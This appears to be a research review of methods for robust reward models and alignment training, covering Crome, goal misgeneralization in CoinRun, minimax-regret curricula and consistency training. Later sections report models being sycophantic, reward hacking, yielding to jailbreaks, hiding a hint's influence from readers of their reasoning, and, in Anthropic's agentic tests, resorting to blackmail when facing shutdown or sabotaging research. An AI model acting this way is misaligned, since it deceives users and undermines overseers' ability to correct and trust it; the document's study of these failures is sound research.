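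$$\|\hat\theta - \theta\|_2 \le K\,\|\theta_{\text{rest}}\|_1 \left(\frac{4}{c} + \sqrt{\frac{8\log(c+s)}{n}}\right)$$

where θ is the list of true weights, θ̂ is the learned list and *K* is a constant. The term θ_rest contains the true weights that remain after setting aside the largest ones, whose number is proportional to *c*.

The number of spurious attributes appears only inside the logarithm, so with five causal attributes, going from a thousand spurious attributes to a million only doubles the number of pairs needed to keep the second term the same. The simpler count for linear models rises by one for each added spurious feature.

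The theorem's assumptions are far from true of real answers and training data. It treats accuracy and length as yes-or-no attributes, although they come in degrees, but this is probably the least serious simplification. It also assumes that the learner is told exactly how much better one answer is than another, while real training data records only which one is better. Finally, it assumes that every edit changes one causal attribute and leaves the others fixed, which the climate edits did not do.

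The theorem also requires that causal attributes never affect spurious ones, but completeness (causal) usually affects length (spurious), because a more complete answer is usually longer. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that some spurious attributes change with the causal ones. This is their main reason for adding ties, which the theorem leaves out.

Even if the assumptions held, the bound would be too loose to be useful. In the proof, *K* is about 5.7 and the number of weights set aside is less than *c*/80. With Crome's five attributes, no weights are set aside, so the bound is at least 4.5 times the sum of the absolute values of the true weights. Setting every weight in the model to zero would guarantee a smaller error.

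The proof also appears to have a gap, because it assumes that the average square of each column of attribute differences is close to 1. Each edit changes only one of the *c* causal attributes, so each causal attribute's column is zero in most pairs and its average square is 4/*c*. The proof therefore requires 4/*c* to be close to 1, but the bound is useful only if it is close to 0. Rescaling the columns would bring their average squares close to 1, but would also magnify the correlations between columns that the proof treats as small.

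Even without this step, if the edits are ideal, any term made up only of spurious attributes cancels out of every pair, however many such terms there are, but terms that combine a spurious attribute with a causal one do not. The conference version omits the theorem and lists formal guarantees as future work.

### Results on RewardBench

RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, using 2,985 prompts in four categories. Srivastava and colleagues trained models based on Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters. A pairwise model compares the two answers and picks the better one, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each answer separately. The table shows percentage accuracy.

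| Design | Training | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Plain | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| Pairwise | RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Pairwise | Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Bradley-Terry | Plain | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Bradley-Terry | RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Bradley-Terry | Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

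Most of Crome's lead comes from safety and, in the pairwise design, reasoning. On Chat-Hard, which contains trickier comparisons, the Bradley-Terry version did 3.3 points worse than RRM. A pairwise model based on Qwen2.5-7B also did about 3 points worse there. On RewardBench 2, a newer test, Crome had the best overall score (63.6%, against 62.0% for RRM and 58.0% for plain training), but it scored lower than plain training in mathematics and in following precise instructions.

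RRM still trailed Crome on RewardBench when given up to 50% more data. Better data made more of a difference. Crome's average lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to about 1.8 when all the methods started from 20,000 questions in Skywork, a stronger preference dataset.

Crome may simply have learned Gemini's judgement from its edits. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that Crome does more than copy Gemini, which scored 85.0% on RewardBench when asked directly, about 3 points below Crome. On safety, however, Gemini and Crome were almost level, at 86.3% and 87.0%, while RRM scored about 74%. Much of Crome's safety gain could therefore have come from Gemini's judgement. Better evidence that the causal attributes matter comes from a version trained on edits to emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice instead, which averaged 4.6 points lower than Crome.

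Crome also seems to depend less on answer length. On 761 pairs where the better answer was shorter by at least 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), plain training scored 63.5%, RRM 67.7% and Crome 83.2%. Some of this improvement may be the same safety gain, since a refusal is usually much shorter than the harmful answer it is paired with.

### Results on altered questions and answers

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the RewardBench examples in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. The changes include adding quotation marks or typos, paraphrasing the text, translating it into Spanish and back, and renaming variables in code. The reward models that scored highest on RewardBench were all brittle. Training with a regularization penalty made a reward model's scores more consistent, and using that model for alignment also led to better outputs.

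Because the benchmark's data had not been released, Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it and reported results for 23 alterations. The pairwise version of Crome beat RRM on 21 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 points. Four alterations account for almost three-quarters of the net gain. Three add a jailbreak prompt, which is text meant to make a model ignore its safety training, and the fourth swaps the usual answer formats in arithmetic problems. The average gain on the other 19 was 3 points, including a loss of 31 points on a test that takes a better and a worse piece of code and appends each to the other.

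Higher starting accuracy is also a major reason for Crome's higher scores. By the paper's measure, the alterations reduced accuracy by 19.8% for Crome, 21.5% for RRM and 21.8% for plain training.

### Which ties help

Srivastava and colleagues compared three kinds of tie. The first uses an irrelevant question, as described above. The second pairs an answer with its paraphrase. The third, a "causally aligned" tie, rewrites the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its own style. The table shows each version's lead over RRM in percentage points.

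| Edited pairs plus | RewardBench | Chat-Hard only | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Irrelevant-question ties | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase ties | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Causally aligned ties | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Irrelevant-question and aligned ties | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

Quality edits alone produced most of the gain on both RewardBench and reWordBench. Adding paraphrase or aligned ties made almost no difference on RewardBench, and adding irrelevant-question ties slightly reduced the lead on reWordBench. These results don't support the paper's claim that every kind of tie beat quality edits alone.

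Irrelevant-question ties mainly helped on Chat-Hard, where they removed a 7-point deficit. RRM uses similar ties and also scores well there, so doing well in this category may depend on learning to check whether an answer fits the question. Aligned ties worked best on altered text, perhaps because they keep the question and vary only the style.

### Choosing answers and training a policy

A reward model can improve outputs without further training of the policy through best-of-*N* selection, in which the policy generates *N* answers and the reward model picks one. When Crome and RRM each picked from 32 answers per RewardBench prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 45% of the time and RRM's 22% of the time, and the rest were ties.

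The safety results are less encouraging. WildGuardTest measures how often the policy complies with harmful requests. Choosing from more answers increased compliance with every reward model, though least with Crome. As *N* rose from 2 to 32, the compliance rate rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the plain reward model, from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome.

Training a policy is a harder test of a reward model, because the policy can learn to produce the features that earn high scores. The 2025 version of the paper did not include this test. For the conference version, Srivastava and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote four answers per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a new pair. The next table shows how often the trained policy won on AlpacaEval 2.0,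 a set of general requests. ODIN is an earlier method that learns separate rewards for quality and length.

| Reward model | Win rate, adjusted for length | Win rate, unadjusted | Average length (plain = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.4 | 77.7 | 100 |
| ODIN | 41.5 | 38.5 | 52 |
| RRM | 56.2 | 79.6 | 106 |
| Crome | 59.9 | 78.5 | 96 |

Crome therefore keeps its advantage under this kind of training, leading RRM by 3.7 points after adjusting for length, though RRM was slightly ahead without the adjustment. The policy trained with Crome still wrote answers almost as long as those from the policy trained with the plain reward model, and 85% longer than those from ODIN's, so Crome may still give some reward for length. These results come from one experiment with one base model, run by the team that designed Crome. The experiment also does not test reinforcement learning, where a policy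 can optimize much harder against a fixed reward model.

Evidence from reinforcement learning comes from a different approach, which adds adversarial samples to the reward model's training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) found that reward models trained this way were harder to exploit and produced better policies. The paper also found RRM's use of answers from other prompts effective, which is some independent support for that method.

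### Rivals from 2026

Several newer methods share Crome's aim but don't rely on edited answers for causal information. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal factors inside the reward model, so that only the causal ones affect the score. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) measures how well an answer fits the intention behind the prompt by trying to predict the prompt from the answer. Adding this measure to the training loss raised a 9-billion-parameter model's benchmark accuracy by 3.6% compared with training without it.

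*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026) uses the stated reason for each preference, which directly indicates the causal feature. Its reward model was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when the data changed, and policies trained with it performed up to twice as well on new tasks.

*HARVE* (2026) still uses pairs but doesn't retrain the model. It comes with a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each matching a good answer with one that exploits a known weakness, and all eight reward models tested failed badly on some types. The method takes a small set of such pairs, finds the main directions in the model's internal representation that are associated with the exploits, and removes them from the weights that produce the final score:

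$$w' = w - UU^\top w$$

where *w* is the original list of weights and the columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the ones to remove. This is close to Bai and colleagues' method of deleting the directions in which noisy pairs differ most. It improved robustness more than fine-tuning did and preserved the models' general ability. The weaknesses seemed to involve several directions at once and not isolated surface cues, much as Bender and colleagues found with image features. But someone has to collect examples of each type of exploit first, which is the kind of list that Crome was designed to avoid.

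## Varying the world so that an agent learns the intended goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Its only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

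Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue a different goal. "Run to the end" is a proxy goal, which matches the intended goal only in training. They argue that such an agent can be more dangerous than one that stops working, because it can use its abilities to bring about much worse outcomes.

Their formal definition requires that the agent earn little reward in the new environment and that its path be more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is following a fixed mechanical rule. In a small grid world, the path of an agent that went to the goal's old location was about 8 million times as probable if the agent was pursuing a goal, while the path of an agent that got stuck was more probable if it was following a rule. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition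 leaves "low reward" unspecified.

An agent running to the right often touches the coin by accident, which makes the results harder to interpret. In a replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive.

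### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed at random in a larger share of the levels. Agents missed the coin much less often with a share of just 2%, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) instead varied how far the coin could be from the right end of the level. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it.

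Moving the coin is a counterfactual edit. The edited copy has the same ground, enemies and end wall as the original level, and only the coin's position differs. An agent that runs to the end earns the full reward in the original but may earn nothing in the copy. The copy is therefore a distinguishing situation, a training situation in which pursuing the proxy goal scores worse than pursuing the intended one. The coin's position is a goal-relevant feature, which is a feature that must vary for the two goals to earn different rewards in training.

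Moving the coin, like a label-flipping edit to a film review, can rule out several proxies at once, including some that nobody has named. CoinRun had at least two, and moving the coin away from the end provides evidence against both. The agent's training used a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the agent had learned to move right.

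Nobody has to label the edited level, because the game gives the reward when the character touches the coin, so the reward is still correct wherever the coin lies. If the designer had instead rewarded reaching the end of the level, the rewards in the original levels would have been identical, but moving the coin would only have trained the agent to ignore it.

The right edit to an environment depends on the proxy. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The line's position already varied in training, so moving it around would not have shown whether colour or shape mattered. In another game, agents used keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys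 outnumbered chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect keys they could not use. The goal-relevant feature in this game is the ratio of keys to chests.

### Why rare distinguishing levels may not be enough

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out when training permits a proxy goal. Let *V*(π; θ) be the average reward that a policy π earns in level θ under the intended goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible policy in that level:

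$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing, by a margin *C*, if some policy that is best for the proxy goal has a regret of more than *C* on the intended goal. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

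Standard training only approximately maximizes average reward over the training levels, so suppose it may stop at any policy within ε of the best average. The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, one of these policies pursues the proxy goal everywhere and falls short by more than β*C* in deployment. Such a policy loses no reward in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

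The second theorem concerns minimax regret, an objective that judges a policy by the levels where its regret is greatest. An adversary chooses those levels, and training tries to make the regret there as small as possible. Some policy is best in every level and so has no regret anywhere. Any policy within ε of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε, whatever levels the adversary chooses, and so satisfies

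$$V(\pi;\Lambda) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda) - \varepsilon$$

for every possible mixture of levels Λ, including the one in deployment.

Suppose a mouse is being trained to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of the training levels and somewhere else in 1%, and a loss of up to 2% is acceptable in training. For simplicity, the mouse earns 1 for finding the cheese and 0 for missing it.

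| Policy | Average reward in training | Greatest regret in any level | Reward if the cheese is never in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Standard training may stop at the first policy, because its average of 0.99 is within 0.02 of the best. Minimax regret rules that policy out, because the adversary can choose to present only levels with the cheese elsewhere, where the policy's regret is 1.

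Raising the share of distinguishing levels above the tolerance doesn't completely solve the problem. At 10%, with the same tolerance, a policy that always goes to the corner loses 0.1 and is no longer acceptable. But a policy that goes to the corner in only a fifth of the distinguishing levels loses 0.02, so it may still be acceptable under standard training.

The first theorem shows that standard training may end with the proxy goal, but not that it will. Which goal the agent learns also depends on which is easier for it to learn. The second theorem assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about the level. If two mazes look identical but have the cheese in different places, no policy is best in both, and the guarantee weakens. The guarantee also depends on measuring regret and not just reward. An adversary that looks for levels with low reward will choose mazes where walls cut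 the mouse off from the cheese, and the agent learns nothing from these. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, impossible levels made up about 80% of the adversary's collection for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of the levels their program generated with the cheese in the corner.

### Random variation against an adversary

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three grid worlds. The first was the maze with cheese in the corner. The second added a dish, which sat in the same place as the cheese in non-distinguishing levels. The third used keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10% and tested each agent on levels that were mostly distinguishing.

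Domain randomization, the standard method, draws training levels at random from a fixed mixture. It needed about 10% distinguishing levels in the tasks with the cheese in the corner and with the keys and chests, but only about 1% in the task with the dish. Longer training helped a little. In the dish maze, an agent trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps, but at lower percentages even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the adversarial methods achieved in 200 million.

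The simpler adversary keeps a collection of 4,096 levels, and the agent trains only on these. The adversary repeatedly samples new levels from the same mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest regret. A second adversary, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to levels that the agent has just trained on, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. Once a high-regret level turns up, ACCEL can fill the collection with variants of it. In the main experiments its edits never moved the cheese, so it could make variants of distinguishing levels but could not create them from other levels.

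With the cheese in the corner, all the adversarial methods succeeded when the share of distinguishing levels was 1%. ACCEL did best when a separate program calculated the exact regret by solving each level. It then worked in all three worlds at every share above zero. At a share of 0.001%, a full run of domain randomization in the maze would include only about 16 distinguishing levels among 1.6 million.

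The adversaries still failed in several cases:

- Without exact regret, they had to compare the agent's latest reward with the highest reward it had ever earned in that level. With many keys and few chests, the agent seldom earned much by chance. If it has never opened more than one chest, its estimated regret is zero even when three are within reach. ACCEL then did worse than domain randomization.
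- With no distinguishing levels in the mixture, the main methods had nothing to select or copy. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere succeeded even then.
- Some agents that did well overall had blind spots, particular cheese positions where they still failed.

How easily the agent notices the proxy also matters. In the dish maze, the agent's input described the dish six times and the cheese once, to make the dish more tempting. When the input described each of them once, even domain randomization worked fairly well with small shares of distinguishing levels.

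### The two assumptions

An adversary reduces the need for prior knowledge, because nobody has to identify the proxy goal or the levels that expose it. This resembles Bender and colleagues' loop for images, in which the classifier's mistakes determine the edits. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include distinguishing levels and that the reward in those levels is reliable.

The first assumption shifts the choice of which features to vary to the generator's designer. The adversary could expose the corner as a proxy only because someone had written a generator that could place the cheese elsewhere. If a generator can't vary a goal-relevant feature, the adversary can't find environments where that feature varies, however long it searches.

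The second assumption is easy to meet in a maze, where a line of code checks whether the mouse has reached the cheese. It is much harder for a goal such as giving honest advice. Designers usually check a reward in ordinary situations, and distinguishing situations are by definition unusual. An adversary could worsen the effects of a faulty reward by repeatedly selecting any level in which good behaviour scored badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect adversaries to get better at finding rare failures as AI systems become more capable, but that improvement would not correct a faulty reward.

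The timing of the variation may also matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained most of them again on a second object. When offered pairs of objects, the agents still valued features of the first object, even those the second one lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second object's new feature. Brown and Young did not test distinguishing levels, but their results suggest that including such levels from the start would be safer than adding them after a proxy goal has formed.

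### Recombining recorded experience

Sometimes there is no simulator to edit, only a record of what an agent did. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) make new experience from such records in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*. Their method works because most things in a scene don't affect each other at any given moment. For example, two billiard balls at opposite ends of a table move independently until they meet, so the method can copy one ball's movement into a recording of another shot.

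Each recorded transition consists of a state, an action and the next state. The procedure, CoDA, has four steps.

1. Take two transitions and work out, for each, which parts of the state and action influence which parts of the next state.
2. Find a part, or group of parts, that is independent of the rest in both transitions.
3. Copy the first transition, but take that part's state, action and next state from the second.
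4. Check the result. If the swapped part would now interact with something, for example because two balls would collide, discard it.

With *n* recordings of *m* independent parts, there are up to *nᵐ* combinations. A thousand recordings of three balls that never collide would give up to a billion.

Pitis and colleagues tested this on a version of the video game Pong, using only recorded play. The table shows the average success rate as a percentage.

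| Recorded transitions | No recombination | Equal number of recombined transitions | Three times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 43.8 | 40.9 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 85.0 | 87.8 |

Recombination helped about as much as doubling the real data. It also about doubled the speed of learning in two simulated robot tasks that involved pushing or sliding objects, where the researchers treated objects more than 10 cm apart as independent. In a game with bouncing shapes, a neural network learned which parts were independent, and agents trained on the recombined data learned faster. Using the same network to predict whole new transitions worked poorly. Learning whether two things interact seems to be easier than predicting exactly what they will do.

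These experiments measured how fast agents learned, not which goal they learned, but we can infer from the procedure which ambiguities it could remove. Suppose the cheese and the dish are always together in the recordings, though in a different place each time. Taking the cheese's position from one recording and the dish's from another would separate them. But if the cheese is always in the corner, every swap leaves it there. Recombination can break a link between two parts of a scene, but it can't give any part a value that nobody recorded. It also can't separate an object's colour from its shape if the data represent the object as one part.

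Even swapping the cheese and the dish has two complications. First, if both disappear when the mouse arrives, the arrival is an interaction between all three, and the check would prevent a swap at the step that earns the reward. Second, the new transitions need rewards. Pitis and colleagues calculated them from the known rule in the game with bouncing shapes, but in Pong they used a reward function learned from the recordings. A function learned from recordings in which cheese and dish always coincide might well reward the dish, and the agent would then learn the proxy goal from the recombined data.

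### Levels from generative models

Newer methods generate levels instead of recombining old ones. The August 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* lists adversarial design, code written by language models and learned world models among the current approaches. A world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent will see after each action, so an agent can use its predictions as a training environment.

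Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, combined a world model with the kind of level selection described above. They trained the model on a million recorded steps from each of seven games, including CoinRun and a maze, and trained agents entirely inside it. On unseen levels of the real games, the agents averaged 6.2 in CoinRun and 5.4 in the maze, compared with 5.3 and 4.3 for the best method without a world model. Much of the gain came from selecting the starting points, since agents trained from random ones averaged 5.4 and 4.6.

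This does not automatically satisfy either of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' assumptions. Every imagined episode begins from a recorded state, and the coin is always at the far right in the original design of CoinRun, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A second network learns to predict the reward from the same recordings, which don't show whether the agent was rewarded for reaching the coin or the end of the level.

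*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) avoids the problem of learned physics by having a language model write each level as a program, which the ordinary game engine runs. In Craftax, a complex survival game, this raised average reward by 17% over the strongest alternative. The language model can change almost anything in a level, including the rules of combat, so the method is a promising way to vary goal-relevant features. But the agents tended to ignore a level's special goal and collect the game's easy early rewards until the researchers added a large bonus for reaching the goal.

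Their rule for selecting levels could also miss a proxy goal. It gives priority to levels that are neither too easy nor too hard, which it identifies by a high value of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. A mouse that always goes to the corner never finds cheese placed elsewhere, so *p* is 0 and the level scores 0, although its regret is as high as possible. The CoinRun agent touched the coin by accident 59% of the time, which would give a score of 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. Such a rule would therefore detect a proxy goal only when the agent sometimes succeeds by luck.

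An adversary working with a learned model can also exploit the model's errors. *PROWL* (2026) describes an adversary that searches for situations a world model predicts badly, so that the model can train on them. In one run, the adversary found that shaking the camera produced large errors, but the model learned nothing useful from them.

Generated worlds are already good enough to teach practical skills. In *EmbodiedGen V2* (2026), training in generated 3D worlds raised success from 9.7% to 79.8% in simulation and from 21.7% to 75.0% on real robot tasks. But these figures measure ability, which the CoinRun agent also had without having learned the intended goal. Google DeepMind (2025) describes SIMA 2, an agent that improves itself in worlds generated by the company's Genie model, while the language model Gemini sets an initial task and estimates the reward. With such a system, designers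 could probably generate a distinguishing situation just by describing it, but whether the agent then learned the intended goal would depend on whether Gemini estimated the reward correctly in that situation.

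## Varying situations in the alignment training of language models

The training situations of a language model are stretches of text rather than mazes or game levels, and developers can vary them in two ways. The first is to make label-preserving edits, which change the context but keep the right behaviour fixed. For example, the model should refuse to help a user forge a prescription whether the request comes in a plain chat window, the developer has attached a list of software tools, or the developer has given the model another name. The second is to change the decision itself, for example from whether to refuse a request to whether to accept being shut down. This takes more work because someone has to determine the right behaviour for each new decision.

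Varying training situations requires knowing which dimensions to vary, and nobody has a good list of them for text. A position in a maze has two coordinates, but there is no agreed measure of how far apart two prompts are, or of when a prompt lies outside the training data. Text can also vary along thousands of dimensions, so even a slightly broader training set would spread its examples very thinly. If language models already represent abstract properties such as harm and honesty, varied examples may teach the model to act on the right one. But a model may also represent something like "honesty when someone can check", which would fit ordinary training data just as well. Only experiments can show which property a model picks up.

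### The same question with and without a hint

Consistency training is the purest case of label-preserving augmentation. It trains a model to answer a question the same way whether or not the prompt contains an irrelevant cue. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) applied it to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model that tended to agree with whatever answer the user suggested.

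1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and keep its answer, including the reasoning.
2. Add a hint such as "I think the answer is B" to the question. The program picks the option at random, so the hint is unrelated to the right answer.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the answer from step 1 to the question from step 2.

Nobody has to know the correct answer, because the model supplies its own label. To measure the influence of a cue, they subtract how often the model gives a particular wrong answer without the cue from how often it gives that answer with it:

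$$\mathrm{BRR} = P(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{cue}) - P(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{no cue})$$

The table shows this rate in percentage points for some of the nine cues. Only the first appeared in training. The control is the same model fine-tuned on its own answers to questions without cues. For the last two single cues, the rate is how often the model changed its answer.

| Cue | Before | Control | After |
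|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square beside one option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Order of the two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The training also reduced the influence of most cues that the model had not seen. Across all untrained cues, the average influence fell by 37%, though the control accounts for almost a third of that fall. The influence of the order of the options did not fall, perhaps because that cue contains no text for the model to ignore. Variety mattered here too. The hints came in 64 paraphrases and in different places in the prompt, and with a single wording the average influence fell by only 20%.

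Irpan, Turner and colleagues applied the same method to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They treated jailbreaks, as well as hints, as irrelevant cues, since a harmful request is just as harmful inside a role-play. They trained on requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when disguised. On one test, the share of disguised requests that succeeded fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model also became noticeably less willing to answer harmless requests that looked harmful. A model trained with a gentler version, which matches internal activations instead of words, answered more of the harmless requests (88.3% against 75.5%) but let through far more jailbreaks (38.1% against 5.7%).

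The method depends on the model behaving well without the cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it doesn't by first training models to misbehave in particular ways. Chua and colleagues' method lowered the rate of reward hacking by 48.5 percentage points on average, but raised the rate of sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) by 10 points. Africa and Mani point out that their sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers to the clean prompts too, so the training copied the fault into the answers to cued prompts. The rise in sycophancy came mostly from base models. Models that had been through ordinary preference training showed almost no average change across the consistency methods.

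### What the model learns about the hint

Several changes inside a model can produce a low score for following hints. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small open models with four versions of consistency training. They then tested the models on correct hints and on hints that change position, neither of which the earlier studies had covered.

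All four versions weakened correct hints about as much as wrong ones. This isn't surprising, because a model can satisfy every version of the objective by ignoring the hint. During training, the hint came before the question, and the training usually had less effect when the hint came after the answer options. With the hint at the very end of the prompt, two of the versions removed less than a tenth of the models' original tendency to follow wrong hints. The part of the network that carries hints to the answer was also still active. When the researchers reset a few of its components to the values they had without the hint, 60% to 91% of the remaining hint-induced errors disappeared. Resetting random components fixed at most 12%.

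The loss of correct hints is as much a problem with the edit as with the training. A user's opinion doesn't change the answer to a factual question, but users are sometimes right, so an unsure model has some reason to listen to them. It has no such reason to rely on the word "horror" in a film review. Training a model to treat hints as pure noise makes it ignore any information they carry. Gupta and colleagues tried training targets that depended on whether the hint was correct, but this mostly weakened the whole effect. Nothing in a bare hint shows whether it is right, so doing much better may be impossible without varying the evidence that the user gives.

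Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found a more worrying side effect in two open models, which mentioned a hint less often when it had changed their answer after standard consistency training than they had before. The target answer comes from a prompt without a hint, so training a model to copy it penalises any mention of the hint, even an honest one. For one of the models, OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, the average influence of cues not used in training did not fall at all, so someone reading its reasoning would have had less warning of the same bias.

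Their alternative rewards only the final choice. The model answers each question many times with and without the hint, and each answer to the hinted version earns

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

where *p* is the share of answers that follow the hint, *p*_ref is the share that happen to match it when it is absent, and *T* is 1 if this answer follows the hint and 0 if it doesn't. If the shares are 40% and 5%, an answer that follows the hint earns −0.21 and one that doesn't earns +0.14. The reasoning is free to mention the hint. Susceptibility to untrained cues fell on both models, and neither became significantly less likely to mention them. The method needed as few as 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for the standard one, but it sampled 128 answers to each version of each question.

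The standard method also has a weakness that comes from training on fixed answers. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that a model may memorise the surface of those answers. In their version, the model writes its own answer to the cued prompt, and a frozen copy that sees only the clean prompt scores each word. Training lowers the difference

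$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where *y_t* is the next word, π_θ is the model with the cued prompt *x̃*, and π_T is the frozen copy with the clean prompt *x*. Words that only the cue made likely are therefore the ones that training discourages. Across three models, the rate of giving the user's wrong answer was 15.4% before training, 11.2% with the standard method and 8.1% with the new one. The new method also largely avoided the loss of other abilities, which with the standard method reached 28 points on a mathematics test in one case.

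*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), by other researchers, adds cues such as examples that push the model into another persona, answers that an attacker has already begun, and users who grow frustrated over several turns. Each is still a named cue with a clean version for comparison.

### Adding tools that nobody needs

Sometimes the training data is missing a whole setting, rather than just a cue in the prompt. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which a model acts as an agent in a fictional company. In one, the model reads in the company's emails that it is about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes resorted to blackmail.

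In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this mainly to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chats without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat. They suspect that in an unfamiliar setting, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as it expects an AI in such a story to behave.

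A small counterfactual test supports this. It changed only the AI's name in a scenario where the model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved often when the AI was called Claude, and significantly more often when it had another, randomly chosen name. The name has no bearing on whether sabotage is acceptable, so part of the model's good behaviour depended on a spurious feature.

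Kutasov and colleagues then varied the context in training. The original reinforcement learning tasks mostly contained a harmful request or a jailbreak, with a short system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or none. The researchers added tool definitions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, but left the user's message unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task, and there was always a human in the conversation. Even so, scores on tests of autonomous behaviour improved faster when the training mixture included these versions.

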